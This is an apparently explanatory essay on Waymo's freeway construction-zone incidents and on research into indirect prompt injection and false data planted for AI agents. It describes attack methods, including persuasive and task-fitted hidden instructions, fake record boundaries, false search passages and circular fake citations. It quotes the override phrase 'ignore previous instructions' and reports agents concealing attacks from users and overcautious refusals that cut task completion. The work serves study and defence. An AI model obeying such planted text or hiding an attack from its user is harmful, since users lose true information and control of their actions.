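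Waymo paused its freeway rides that month, and the recall mentioned in the first section followed in June. A recall is a formal filing about a safety defect, and the fix can be a software update. Press figures for the size of Waymo's recall vary, but the notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, covers nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. Waymo's federal filing described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

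On September 20, a few weeks before most of the reported cone incidents in Denver, a Waymo car drove through a farmers' market there while vendors were setting up. The organisers said it went around the barricades, but a local television station reported that someone had moved them aside for vendors and that the car had followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives both versions and records no injuries. If the television report is right, the car gave more weight to another vehicle's entry than to the sign.

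Waymo resumed its freeway rides later in the year, but the problem came back. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, a DMV spokesperson confirmed in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a *traffic break*, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it.

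The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, who described an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. He said the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents on May 18. The ban covers both paid service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

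California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo is still testing with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to reconcile with more than a dozen earlier incursions, or with three cars entering the same closure on the same day. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next probably will too. For the same reason, an attacker's trick that works on one car is likely to work on the whole fleet.

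### The recalls of November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA on November 19, according to the Reuters report *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). In one, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it under what the company called unusual circumstances. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

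The other recall is about junctions where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

The collision suggests a problem with remembering instructions, though the published account is too short to be certain. Some production cars remember signs, which makes sense because a sign still applies when a lorry hides it. But an officer's wave may apply for only a few seconds. If a car loses sight of the officer and keeps obeying the last signal, it may move into traffic that the officer has since released. If it stops at once, it may block the junction.

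NHTSA is also looking into an earlier remedy. In November it opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after they repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated the software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. The freeway closures and the school bus violations are both reasons to test a remedy on the road before relying on it.

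Waymo points to its safety record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Those figures cover only collisions, so they would not change if a car blocked a junction for an hour or drove through an empty construction zone without hitting anything.

### Two kinds of mistake in one fleet

The blackout and the November closures were less than eleven months apart.

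| Event | What the cars encountered | What they did | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | dark signals | crossed more than 7,000, but some waited for confirmation | blocked junctions, service suspended overnight |
| Freeways, April to November 2026 | closed ramps and lanes | drove in | no collisions, two recalls, a state ban |
| Denver, autumn 2026 | cones placed by a hostile man | stayed where they were | about $2,000 in cleaning, cars out of service |
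| Floods, November 2026 | flooded streets | got stuck | traffic jams, service paused |

During the blackout, the cars were mostly overcautious, since many of those waiting could probably have crossed safely by treating the intersections as four-way stops. At the freeway closures, they were clearly undercautious. The Denver case fits neither label well, because a person and a parked vehicle were in the cars' way.

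The evidence points to different problems in December and spring, rather than too much caution followed by too little. During the December blackout, the cars detected that something was unusual and requested help. On the freeways in spring, the software failed to recognise many of the closures, and a car won't request help with a closure it hasn't recognised. Making the cars stop more readily when in doubt would have lengthened the queue in December without necessarily keeping them out of the construction zones.

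Slade's ride may be an exception. If the car tried to change lanes because it had detected the closure, then it recognized the problem but responded wrongly. His account alone isn't enough to establish this, because a car may change lanes for many reasons.

Speed also limits which fallbacks a car can use. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so even if a remote worker answered that quickly, the car could already be well inside a construction zone. Stopping in a fast lane to wait would create a new danger from the traffic behind. The confirmation check that suits a dark junction is therefore of little use on a freeway unless the car recognises the closure from far away or the company already knows about it.

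Any remedy for the freeway problem will make the cars better at noticing cones and more willing to obey them, which road workers need. But a person with a few cones will still be able to stop a robotaxi without finding any fault in its software, because the car has to respond the same way to planted and genuine cones as long as it can't tell them apart.

### Whether the blackout changes played a part

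After the blackout, Waymo promised cars that would act more decisively. Four months later, its cars were driving into construction zones. No regulator, reporter or expert cited here links the two, and neither does Waymo.

A direct link is unlikely because the changes, as Waymo described them, concern power cuts and dark signals, and a freeway closure involves neither. Waymo's cars had also made dangerous mistakes before the changes. When Smith wrote about the blackout, he listed recent incidents in which they had failed to stop for school buses.

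An indirect link is still possible. Waymo also said it was refining its confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet, without saying whether this applied only to dark signals. If the change made the cars less likely to request help in general, some might have entered closures that would previously have prompted a request. But more freeway driving, or a fault in how the software recognises closures, would explain the timing equally well.

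Waymo's records should show whether the cars that entered closed lanes had detected anything unusual, whether they requested confirmation, and whether the software used before the blackout would have requested it. The DMV has said only that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to California's freeways. It has not said when it might decide.

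## Instructions hidden in web pages

A robotaxi has to respect a traffic cone without knowing who put it there, and an agent that reads web pages has much the same problem with text. A page may contain text that the agent treats as an order, and its author could be the site's owner, a business promoting itself or a stranger who left a comment. This is indirect prompt injection, the same kind of attack as the written signs that misdirected experimental drones. On the web, though, an attacker can plant the text for almost nothing and reach every agent that visits the page.

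### How an agent comes to obey a page

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack. It showed that an attacker could leave instructions where someone else's AI system would later find them. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the assistant's software downloads the page, often strips out the formatting, and adds the text to the model's *context*, the single stream of text from which the model works out what to write next. That stream already contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a sentence on the page that reads like an instruction can affect it much as the user's request does. Developers can label the page as untrusted, but the model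 may follow the sentence anyway. If the model can also send emails or click buttons, a planted sentence can cause it to do so.

Greshake and colleagues compare processing an untrusted page to running a program a stranger wrote. They tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open, and found that text invisible to the user could steer the chatbot.

The attack takes much less skill than designing stop-sign stickers. The attacker writes ordinary sentences, needs no access to the model's inner workings, and may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. The text can also arrive by email, or in a snippet the user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot. A short instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less to find on the original page.

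Three years later, developers still had no complete fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions to AI systems in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They checked all 31,206 matches, in groups or one at a time, and confirmed that 15,387 were instructions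 meant for an AI system.

In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages contained at least one confirmed instruction, or about 1 page in 124,000. This base rate is measured, unlike the invented ones in the first section, but it is a minimum and includes many instructions that are not attacks.

The confirmed cases were very repetitive. They fell into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of cases. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, is a command telling the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. People who supply content such as job adverts to a platform wrote 18%, and ordinary users wrote 2% in comments.

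About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends before the page itself. Most of the others were in displayable text that the author had hidden anyway, for instance by giving it the same colour as the background. Of the 4,608 instructions in displayable text, Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 that a visitor could see when they opened the pages in January 2026. (About a third had disappeared by then.)

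Hiding text is different from disguising it. Human visitors won't notice white words on a white background, but anyone who finds them can tell that someone wrote them for a machine. Any innocent explanation has to be about what the words were for.

Many of these instructions had been online for a long time. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an instruction.

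A keyword search finds only wording that matches its list. It misses instructions phrased as ordinary sentences, text in most other languages, words inside images, and pages that mislead agents with false statements without giving any instruction. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the cases tried to replace the model's task outright, but the list affects this figure because many of the phrases they searched for do exactly that. The study therefore gives good evidence of how common crude instructions are but little about well-disguised ones.

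### Pranks, protection and theft

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the cases by apparent purpose. A case can have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Cases | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | random numbers, nonsense, very long output, occasionally a destructive command |
| Protect content | 4,093 | no reuse of personal details or copyrighted work |
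| Expose bots | 3,096 | a particular word in the reply, or contact with a particular address |
| Promote something | 1,521 | praise for a product, a citation, a recommendation of a job applicant |
| Steal information | 13 | the system's hidden instructions or other secrets |
| Unclear | 2,632 | a new task with no evident aim |

*AI threats in the wild*, Google's own scan of Common Crawl published in April 2026, found a similar mixture. Some of the instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to make search assistants favour the writer's business, or to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to extract data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google also has a category for helpful guidance, in which a site's owner asks AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. It notes that the same technique would become malicious if the owner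 asked for misinformation instead.

The category of a case is often unclear from its wording. Khodayari and colleagues classify an instruction to produce endless output as offensive, while Google describes a site that lures AI readers to a page of endless text and counts it as an attempt to deter them. Both could come from a site owner tired of companies copying the site. An order to return random numbers might be meant to spoil a scraper's data, or it might be a developer's joke.

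Websites have long given directions to automated visitors, and well over a thousand now address AI systems directly for defensible reasons. An attacker on the web can therefore claim a legitimate purpose for such instructions, an excuse that someone writing signs for drones did not have. For example, a forum could help keep out bots by asking any AI reading the page to include a certain word, but an attacker could also use that test to learn which visitors obey.

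Articles about prompt injection are a further problem because they quote the phrases that researchers search for. Google says most matches in a simple search are harmless material of this kind, such as research papers and security blogs. To remove these, Google had its Gemini model judge whether each match fitted the page around it, and people then reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches, including tutorials, code examples and news stories.

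Even the real instructions are rarely meant to do anything serious. At most 170 of the 31,206 matches were meant to steal information or run a command such as deleting a database. An agent that assumed every match was an attack of that kind would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. It considers the attempts unsophisticated, and one apparent data theft was a site author's experiment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of live attacks in the same week.

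### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by taking 100 different ones, along with the pages they came from, and asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four versions, for 5,200 runs in all.

| Version of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
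| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. Converting a page to plain text makes hidden text look like ordinary sentences, while the original code contains signs that the author hid it.

The failed runs make the lower two rows look slightly better than they are. Long pages of code were too long for some models to process, so those runs failed before the model could obey or refuse. Without the failed runs, the rates are about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for the full response, still well below 3.9%. Small models failed most often, so this correction is incomplete. The snapshot rarely failed, so it gives the fairest comparison with plain text.

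In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and then complied with it anyway.

These rates apply to mostly crude text and to a task in which the worst result is a bad summary. They don't show what would happen if a skilled attacker targeted an agent that can take actions.

### A competition with concealed attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested this. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In the 41 scenarios, agents used email and other tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or part of a web page.

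For an attack to succeed, the agent generally had to take a specified harmful action and give no sign of the attack in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains the attacker's text. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. A user who missed the deadline would probably think the assistant had been careless.

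The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and agents writing code (2.5%). All of these models now have successors, so the rates don't describe today's best agents.

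The two conditions give roughly

$$P(\text{success})\approx P(\text{harmful action})\times P(\text{reply conceals it}\mid\text{harmful action}).$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in its reply in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of attempts. Counting harmful actions alone would therefore have given much higher success rates for both models.

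Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both.

But a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. The actual chances varied a lot between scenarios, since nobody broke the model in 24 of the 37 that counted towards its score.

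Attacks that worked on a strong model tended to work on weaker ones. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a page therefore has reason to develop the text against the most robust one available.

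The competition's rules required only that the agent's reply conceal the attack, so the planted text didn't have to look innocent, and much of it would have seemed bizarre to a person. In one successful template, the attacker told the model it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. Near-copies of that template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A user may not notice such an attack, but an investigator who opened the email would find the evidence at once.

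### Wording that fits the task

Some wordings of a hidden instruction work much better than others. Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested this in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), using 18 everyday tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They wrote 35 types of message by combining seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with five techniques for manipulating language models. Each message came with a button or link, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site.

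Across six models and 3,780 runs, the attacks succeeded 25% of the time, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures aren't comparable with the competition's, because here a single click counted as a success and the agent didn't have to conceal anything.

Buttons worked far better than links. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, three models clicked the button in 46% to 66% of runs but the link in only 6% to 9%. The persuasive text was otherwise matched, so the difference comes from using a button instead of a link.

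The familiar order to ignore previous instructions was the least effective of the five techniques. It accounted for 110 of the 948 successes, or about 15% of the 756 runs that used it. Strings of text added to confuse the model accounted for 232, or about 31% of the same number of runs. The web scans searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which is another reason not to judge the danger from what they found.

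Korgul and colleagues also adapted the message to the user's task, changing no more than a fifth of the wording. For example, they replaced "the content" with a reference to the meeting's details. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on one calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on one food-delivery task. The researchers caution that two tasks are a small sample. An attacker could often make such changes without knowing the user, since most people who send an agent to a calendar event want to know about it.

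The messages were still poorly hidden from people. They averaged 787 characters, and on the calendar site, anyone who looked at the event would have seen several sentences of strange instructions in place of its location.

### Hiding an instruction in ordinary text

An attacker could make a planted instruction less conspicuous by surrounding it with normal material. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects an attack's strength. They gave agents 181 tasks involving web pages, emails, files, calendars and bank transactions, each containing a planted instruction. The instruction appeared among the information the agent needed for its task in one version, and alone in the other.

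The table shows how often three Qwen models caused a harmful outcome. The attacker orders the model to disregard its instructions in the "ignore" wording and presents the request as a high priority in the "important" wording.

| Model | "Ignore", in ordinary text | "Important", in ordinary text | "Important", alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.6% | 24.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2.2% | 21.0% | 35.4% |
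| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.0% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

Surrounding the instruction with ordinary text cut the success of the "important" wording by 27% to 41%. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stealth and strength, because the surrounding text makes the instruction harder to notice but also dilutes it. Another explanation is that the ordinary text gave the agent something else to do. When the instruction appeared alone, the agent lacked the information to carry out the user's request, so it could act only on the attacker's.

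The wording of the hidden instruction mattered much more than the text around it. Changing "ignore" to "important" multiplied harmful outcomes by 5 to 40, while removing the ordinary text less than doubled them. Some stronger models resisted every wording they were tested on in ordinary text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in at most about 1% of those tasks.

Korgul and colleagues' messages became more effective when they fitted the task. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but the two studies changed different things. Korgul and colleagues made the instruction itself sound like a step in the user's task, while Li and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed the text around it. An attacker might get both benefits by placing a task-related instruction in an ordinary page, though neither study tested that exact combination against its alternatives.

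The amount of surrounding text also depends on who the attacker is. Li and colleagues use the mixed version to represent an attacker who can only add to a legitimate page, for instance in a comment, and the bare version to represent one who controls the whole page. The commenter's attack is weaker, but being on a legitimate site helps disguise it.

An agent can also resist an instruction without recognising it as an attack. With the "ignore" wording in ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in only 3.9% of tasks, but it showed clear awareness of the attack in 2.8%. In most tasks it did what the user had asked. That is good for the user, but nobody gets a warning, and the attacker can keep trying other wordings on the same page.

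### Instructions that resemble marketing

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to ordinary business content. Sellers attach instructions to their own product listings, for an assistant that helps a user choose between three options. The seller can't see the user's information or change any facts about the products. The seller asks the assistant to keep the seller's product in focus, connect it with whatever the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

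The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and had six models, including GPT-5, play the users. In three test environments, the instructions raised the share of users who chose the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points, compared with neutral text. The product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of the cases it was lower in quality and more expensive than its rivals.

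All the users were simulated, so the effect on real customers could be much smaller, since people may ignore a recommendation or check the prices themselves. Anyone who reads the text the assistant received can also recognise the instructions. But a customer sees only a relevant recommendation with true statements about the product, which an honest assistant might also have made. Even a customer who later regretted the purchase would have little reason to look for an instruction in the listing.

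## False information planted where agents read

The sellers' hidden text gave the assistant instructions. An attacker can also mislead an agent without instructions, by planting a false claim, a fake review or an invented record where the agent will read it. A filter that searches for commands will not detect this. The web is also full of honest mistakes that look the same, so someone who traces a false statement to its author may be told only that it was an error.

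Search tools can't easily filter out such text either. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives two example sentences about Mount Everest, one placing it between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. Both are about the mountain's location, so a search for that location is likely to return both. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that attackers design planted documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that checks only the wording relies on something the attacker controls.

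### False passages among the search results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a program between AI agents and their tools to change what the tools returned. In one set of tests, the agents used ten passages from a search to judge whether 150 factual claims were true. The researchers made one, three or five of the passages false and measured the *drift rate*, the share of the agents' verdicts that were wrong.

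| Model | No false passages | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

One false passage among ten raised the overall error rate from 7.9% to 40.2%, while increasing the number of false passages from three to five added only two percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads.

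Zhan and colleagues also varied the style of the false passages. Neutral text written like a news agency report produced a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for formal text full of citations and 36.9% for informal rumour. They suggest that training has taught models to distrust openly persuasive text but not plain statements, though they didn't test this explanation. The result helps an attacker who wants an innocent excuse, because a dull, false sentence looks more like an editor's mistake than a fake study does.

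An attacker might also discredit a true claim by making it sound uncertain. The researchers wrote pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the cautiously worded true claims and 6.8% of the confidently worded ones. But these are only about ten and five errors, respectively, across all five models, so the difference could be due to chance.

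### What the drift rate leaves out

An agent that isn't sure can decline to give a verdict, which is called *abstention*. Write $r$ for the agent's verdict, $y$ for the correct one and $\bot$ for an abstention. The drift rate is

$$\mathrm{DR}=P(r\neq y\mid r\neq\bot).$$

The condition after the bar removes abstentions from the count. This makes sense for measuring how often an agent adopts a false belief, since an agent that admits it doesn't know hasn't adopted one, but it also hides overcaution.

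Suppose two agents judge the same 100 claims. Agent A gives a verdict on all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so its drift rate is 40%. Agent B gives a verdict on only 20 and gets 16 right and 4 wrong, so its drift rate is 20%. B looks twice as good. If B's 16 right answers are among A's 60, however, B abstained on 44 claims that the evidence was good enough to settle. With an abstention rate of $a$, the share of all claims that an agent gets right is

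$$(1-a)(1-\mathrm{DR}),$$

which is 60% for A and 16% for B.

The drift rate can also rise when an agent makes no additional mistakes. If A started abstaining on 30 of the claims it had been getting right, its 40 errors would be out of 70 verdicts, a drift rate of 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower drift rate with five false passages than with three. A change in how often it abstained could explain this, but Zhan and colleagues don't report abstention rates. With about 150 claims per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

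A small test of defences in the same paper measured how caution affects ordinary tasks as well as attacks. Telling agents to scrutinise what their tools returned cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 14%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed when no attacker was present from 83% to 54%, because they rejected legitimate results. A filter that removed statistically unusual text did worse on both measures, with 22% attack success and 48% of tasks completed. Relaxing the filter's threshold raised task completion by ten percentage points.

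*PRA-RAG* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring a defence to keep accuracy above a chosen minimum while reducing attack success. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but fail the accuracy requirement.

### Fake papers that cite each other

Zhan and colleagues also tried to waste the agents' time. They added invented papers that cited each other in a circle to a real collection of 9,878 academic papers. An agent reviewing the literature could then follow references from one fake to the next until it had used up its ten tool calls.

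They repeated both kinds of test on five newer models. The drift rates below are for five false passages out of ten.

| Model | Drift rate | Runs that opened a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The average drift rate fell from 58.4% in the older group to 42.5% in the newer one, but agents fell for the traps just as often as before. Without Llama 3, which rarely used its tools properly, the average was 72.7% in both groups.

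Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and avoiding traps are separate abilities. But in the newer group, the two models with the lowest drift rates also opened fake papers least often, and five models are too few to establish whether the abilities are separate.

The paper describes agents collapsing into infinite loops, but in its own breakdown of the older models' runs, only 0.9% returned to the fake papers repeatedly. Another 30.6% returned once and then ran out of steps, and 27.0% opened a fake paper without looping. Opening a fake paper also doesn't mean the agent believed it. Agents noticed some of the worse forgeries, since papers with obvious flaws caught 26% of runs, compared with 55% for the most convincing ones.

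### Text that passes for a trusted record

An agent's tools usually return information in records. The tool fills in some parts, such as the sender of an email or the author of a comment, while strangers write others, such as the message. An agent that follows advice only from a project's maintainers relies on the author's name being correct.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed how a stranger can fake the parts of a record that an agent trusts. The attacker writes a message containing text that looks like the start of another record, with a false author or sender. Ordinary software follows exact rules about where a record begins and ends, so it treats the text as one message. A language model infers the boundaries from how the text looks, so it may treat the message as two records. In tests on GPT-5.2 with records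 such as emails and comments, imitations with the wrong punctuation worked 36% to 43% of the time, about as often as a closer imitation (42%). Accuracy mattered more for fake buttons on web pages, where exact imitations always worked and rough ones worked 20% to 53% of the time.

The agent then carries on with the user's task, but with false facts. The researchers made this work on several products.

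| What the attacker faked | Products affected | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| a button's label, inside a product review | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | clicked a button the user hadn't asked for |
| a maintainer's advice, inside a comment | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | ran the attacker's command |
| a completed check, inside a description of new code | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | accepted malicious code without reading it |
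| the sender of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | named the wrong sender |

*Agent Data Injection* describes a request to summarise reviews that ended with Claude's browser agent ordering a product, and says the attack still works on Claude Opus 4.8. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the agents' makers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

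Defences against hidden instructions did little to stop attacks that used fake records. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, hidden instructions succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time, while fake records succeeded 49.1% of the time. A filter trained to spot malicious instructions flagged 326 of 935 hidden instructions but none of the 108 fake records. A second model checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request. Because they did, it flagged only 14 of the 108, and only one of those for the right reason.

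Fake records are harder to pass off as innocent than false claims. If a product review imitates a button's label, a shopper may not understand it, but an investigator will see that somebody wrote it for a machine. A review that only misstates the product's battery life contains no such evidence.

False records can also sit in places users never look. According to Notebookcheck, the security company Zenity found that an attacker can plant invented entries in a browser's history, and that AI assistants later treat those entries as facts about the user. The entries remain until someone deletes them by hand. When Zenity reported its findings on AI browsers, some makers issued patches, while others said the behaviour was intended.

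### False evidence in security puzzles

Companies also use agents to look for security problems, which involves reading material an attacker may have written. A forged log entry marking an incident as resolved could lead an agent to stop investigating, without containing any instruction to do so.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested false evidence in hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a website and use it to recover a secret string called a flag. The researchers built 11 puzzles and added one trap at a time from a set of 14, without changing the real weakness or its solution. The traps included a link to a fake administrator page and a misleading example of what a flag looks like. Some traps were instructions, and others were only false clues.

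Without traps, six models recovered 41% of the flags. The researchers then compared results with and without traps on the five puzzles the models had solved most often. Performance dropped most for GPT-OSS 120B, which typically recovered half to two-thirds fewer flags when traps pointed to a false goal or a tempting dead end. Gemma 4 31B recovered almost as many flags as it had without traps, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash was in between. GPT-5 also recovered somewhat fewer flags, though the researchers tested it only on the five traps that had most reduced the other models' results.

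Even successful agents typically needed about 20 more turns. Gemma usually solved one of the database puzzles in about 10 turns. With a fake error page, it still solved the puzzle every time but took 39 more turns. A score that counts only solved puzzles wouldn't show the extra turns, much as a drift rate doesn't show abstentions.

The traps included links that no one needed for the solution, so the researchers could see when an agent followed one.

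| Model | Runs that followed a false link | Solved after following it | Solved without following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed false links most often and was no less successful when it did. It spent about 4 steps on them, compared with about 14 for GPT-OSS. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that giving up on a false lead matters more than never following one. This is plausible, but the last two columns don't prove it, because an agent already struggling with a puzzle has more reason to try every link.

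The study doesn't compare the traps with harmless clutter. Real websites contain abandoned pages and outdated notes, and an agent might waste nearly as many turns on those, so we can't tell how much of the extra effort came from the deception and how much from having more to read. Each combination of model, puzzle and trap also had only five trials.

### Independent sources

If no single statement looks wrong, an agent can compare statements with one another. Unlike trying to detect attacks, this doesn't require the agent to know whether a false statement is malicious. A comparison that exposes an honest error will also expose a lie, so comparing is useful even though attacks are rare.

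The agent does have to compare sources. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Several independent articles supported each true answer. The study then put one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could run unlimited searches. The agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

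*MIRAGE* (2025) reports an experiment with one planted document and between one and five correct ones. Each additional correct document weakened the attack, but it still worked to some extent with all five.

Simple agreement fails when one attacker writes several of the sources. Suppose an agent reads five pages and accepts the majority's answer. Each honest page is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and as a worst case every wrong page gives the same wrong answer. If the attacker wrote $m$ of the five pages, the majority is wrong when at least $3-m$ of the honest pages are:

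$$P(\text{majority wrong})=P(X\geq 3-m),\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(5-m,\;0.1).$$

| Pages the attacker wrote | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 100% |

Honest mistakes are usually scattered, so voting tends to cancel them out. The attacker's pages all make the same mistake on purpose.

Real systems can be more fragile than this calculation suggests. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence that screens documents before adding them to a collection, ranks search results by how trustworthy they seem, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1%. When the researchers changed only the formatting of the planted documents, all 500 they tested got past the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared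 with 56% with no defence.

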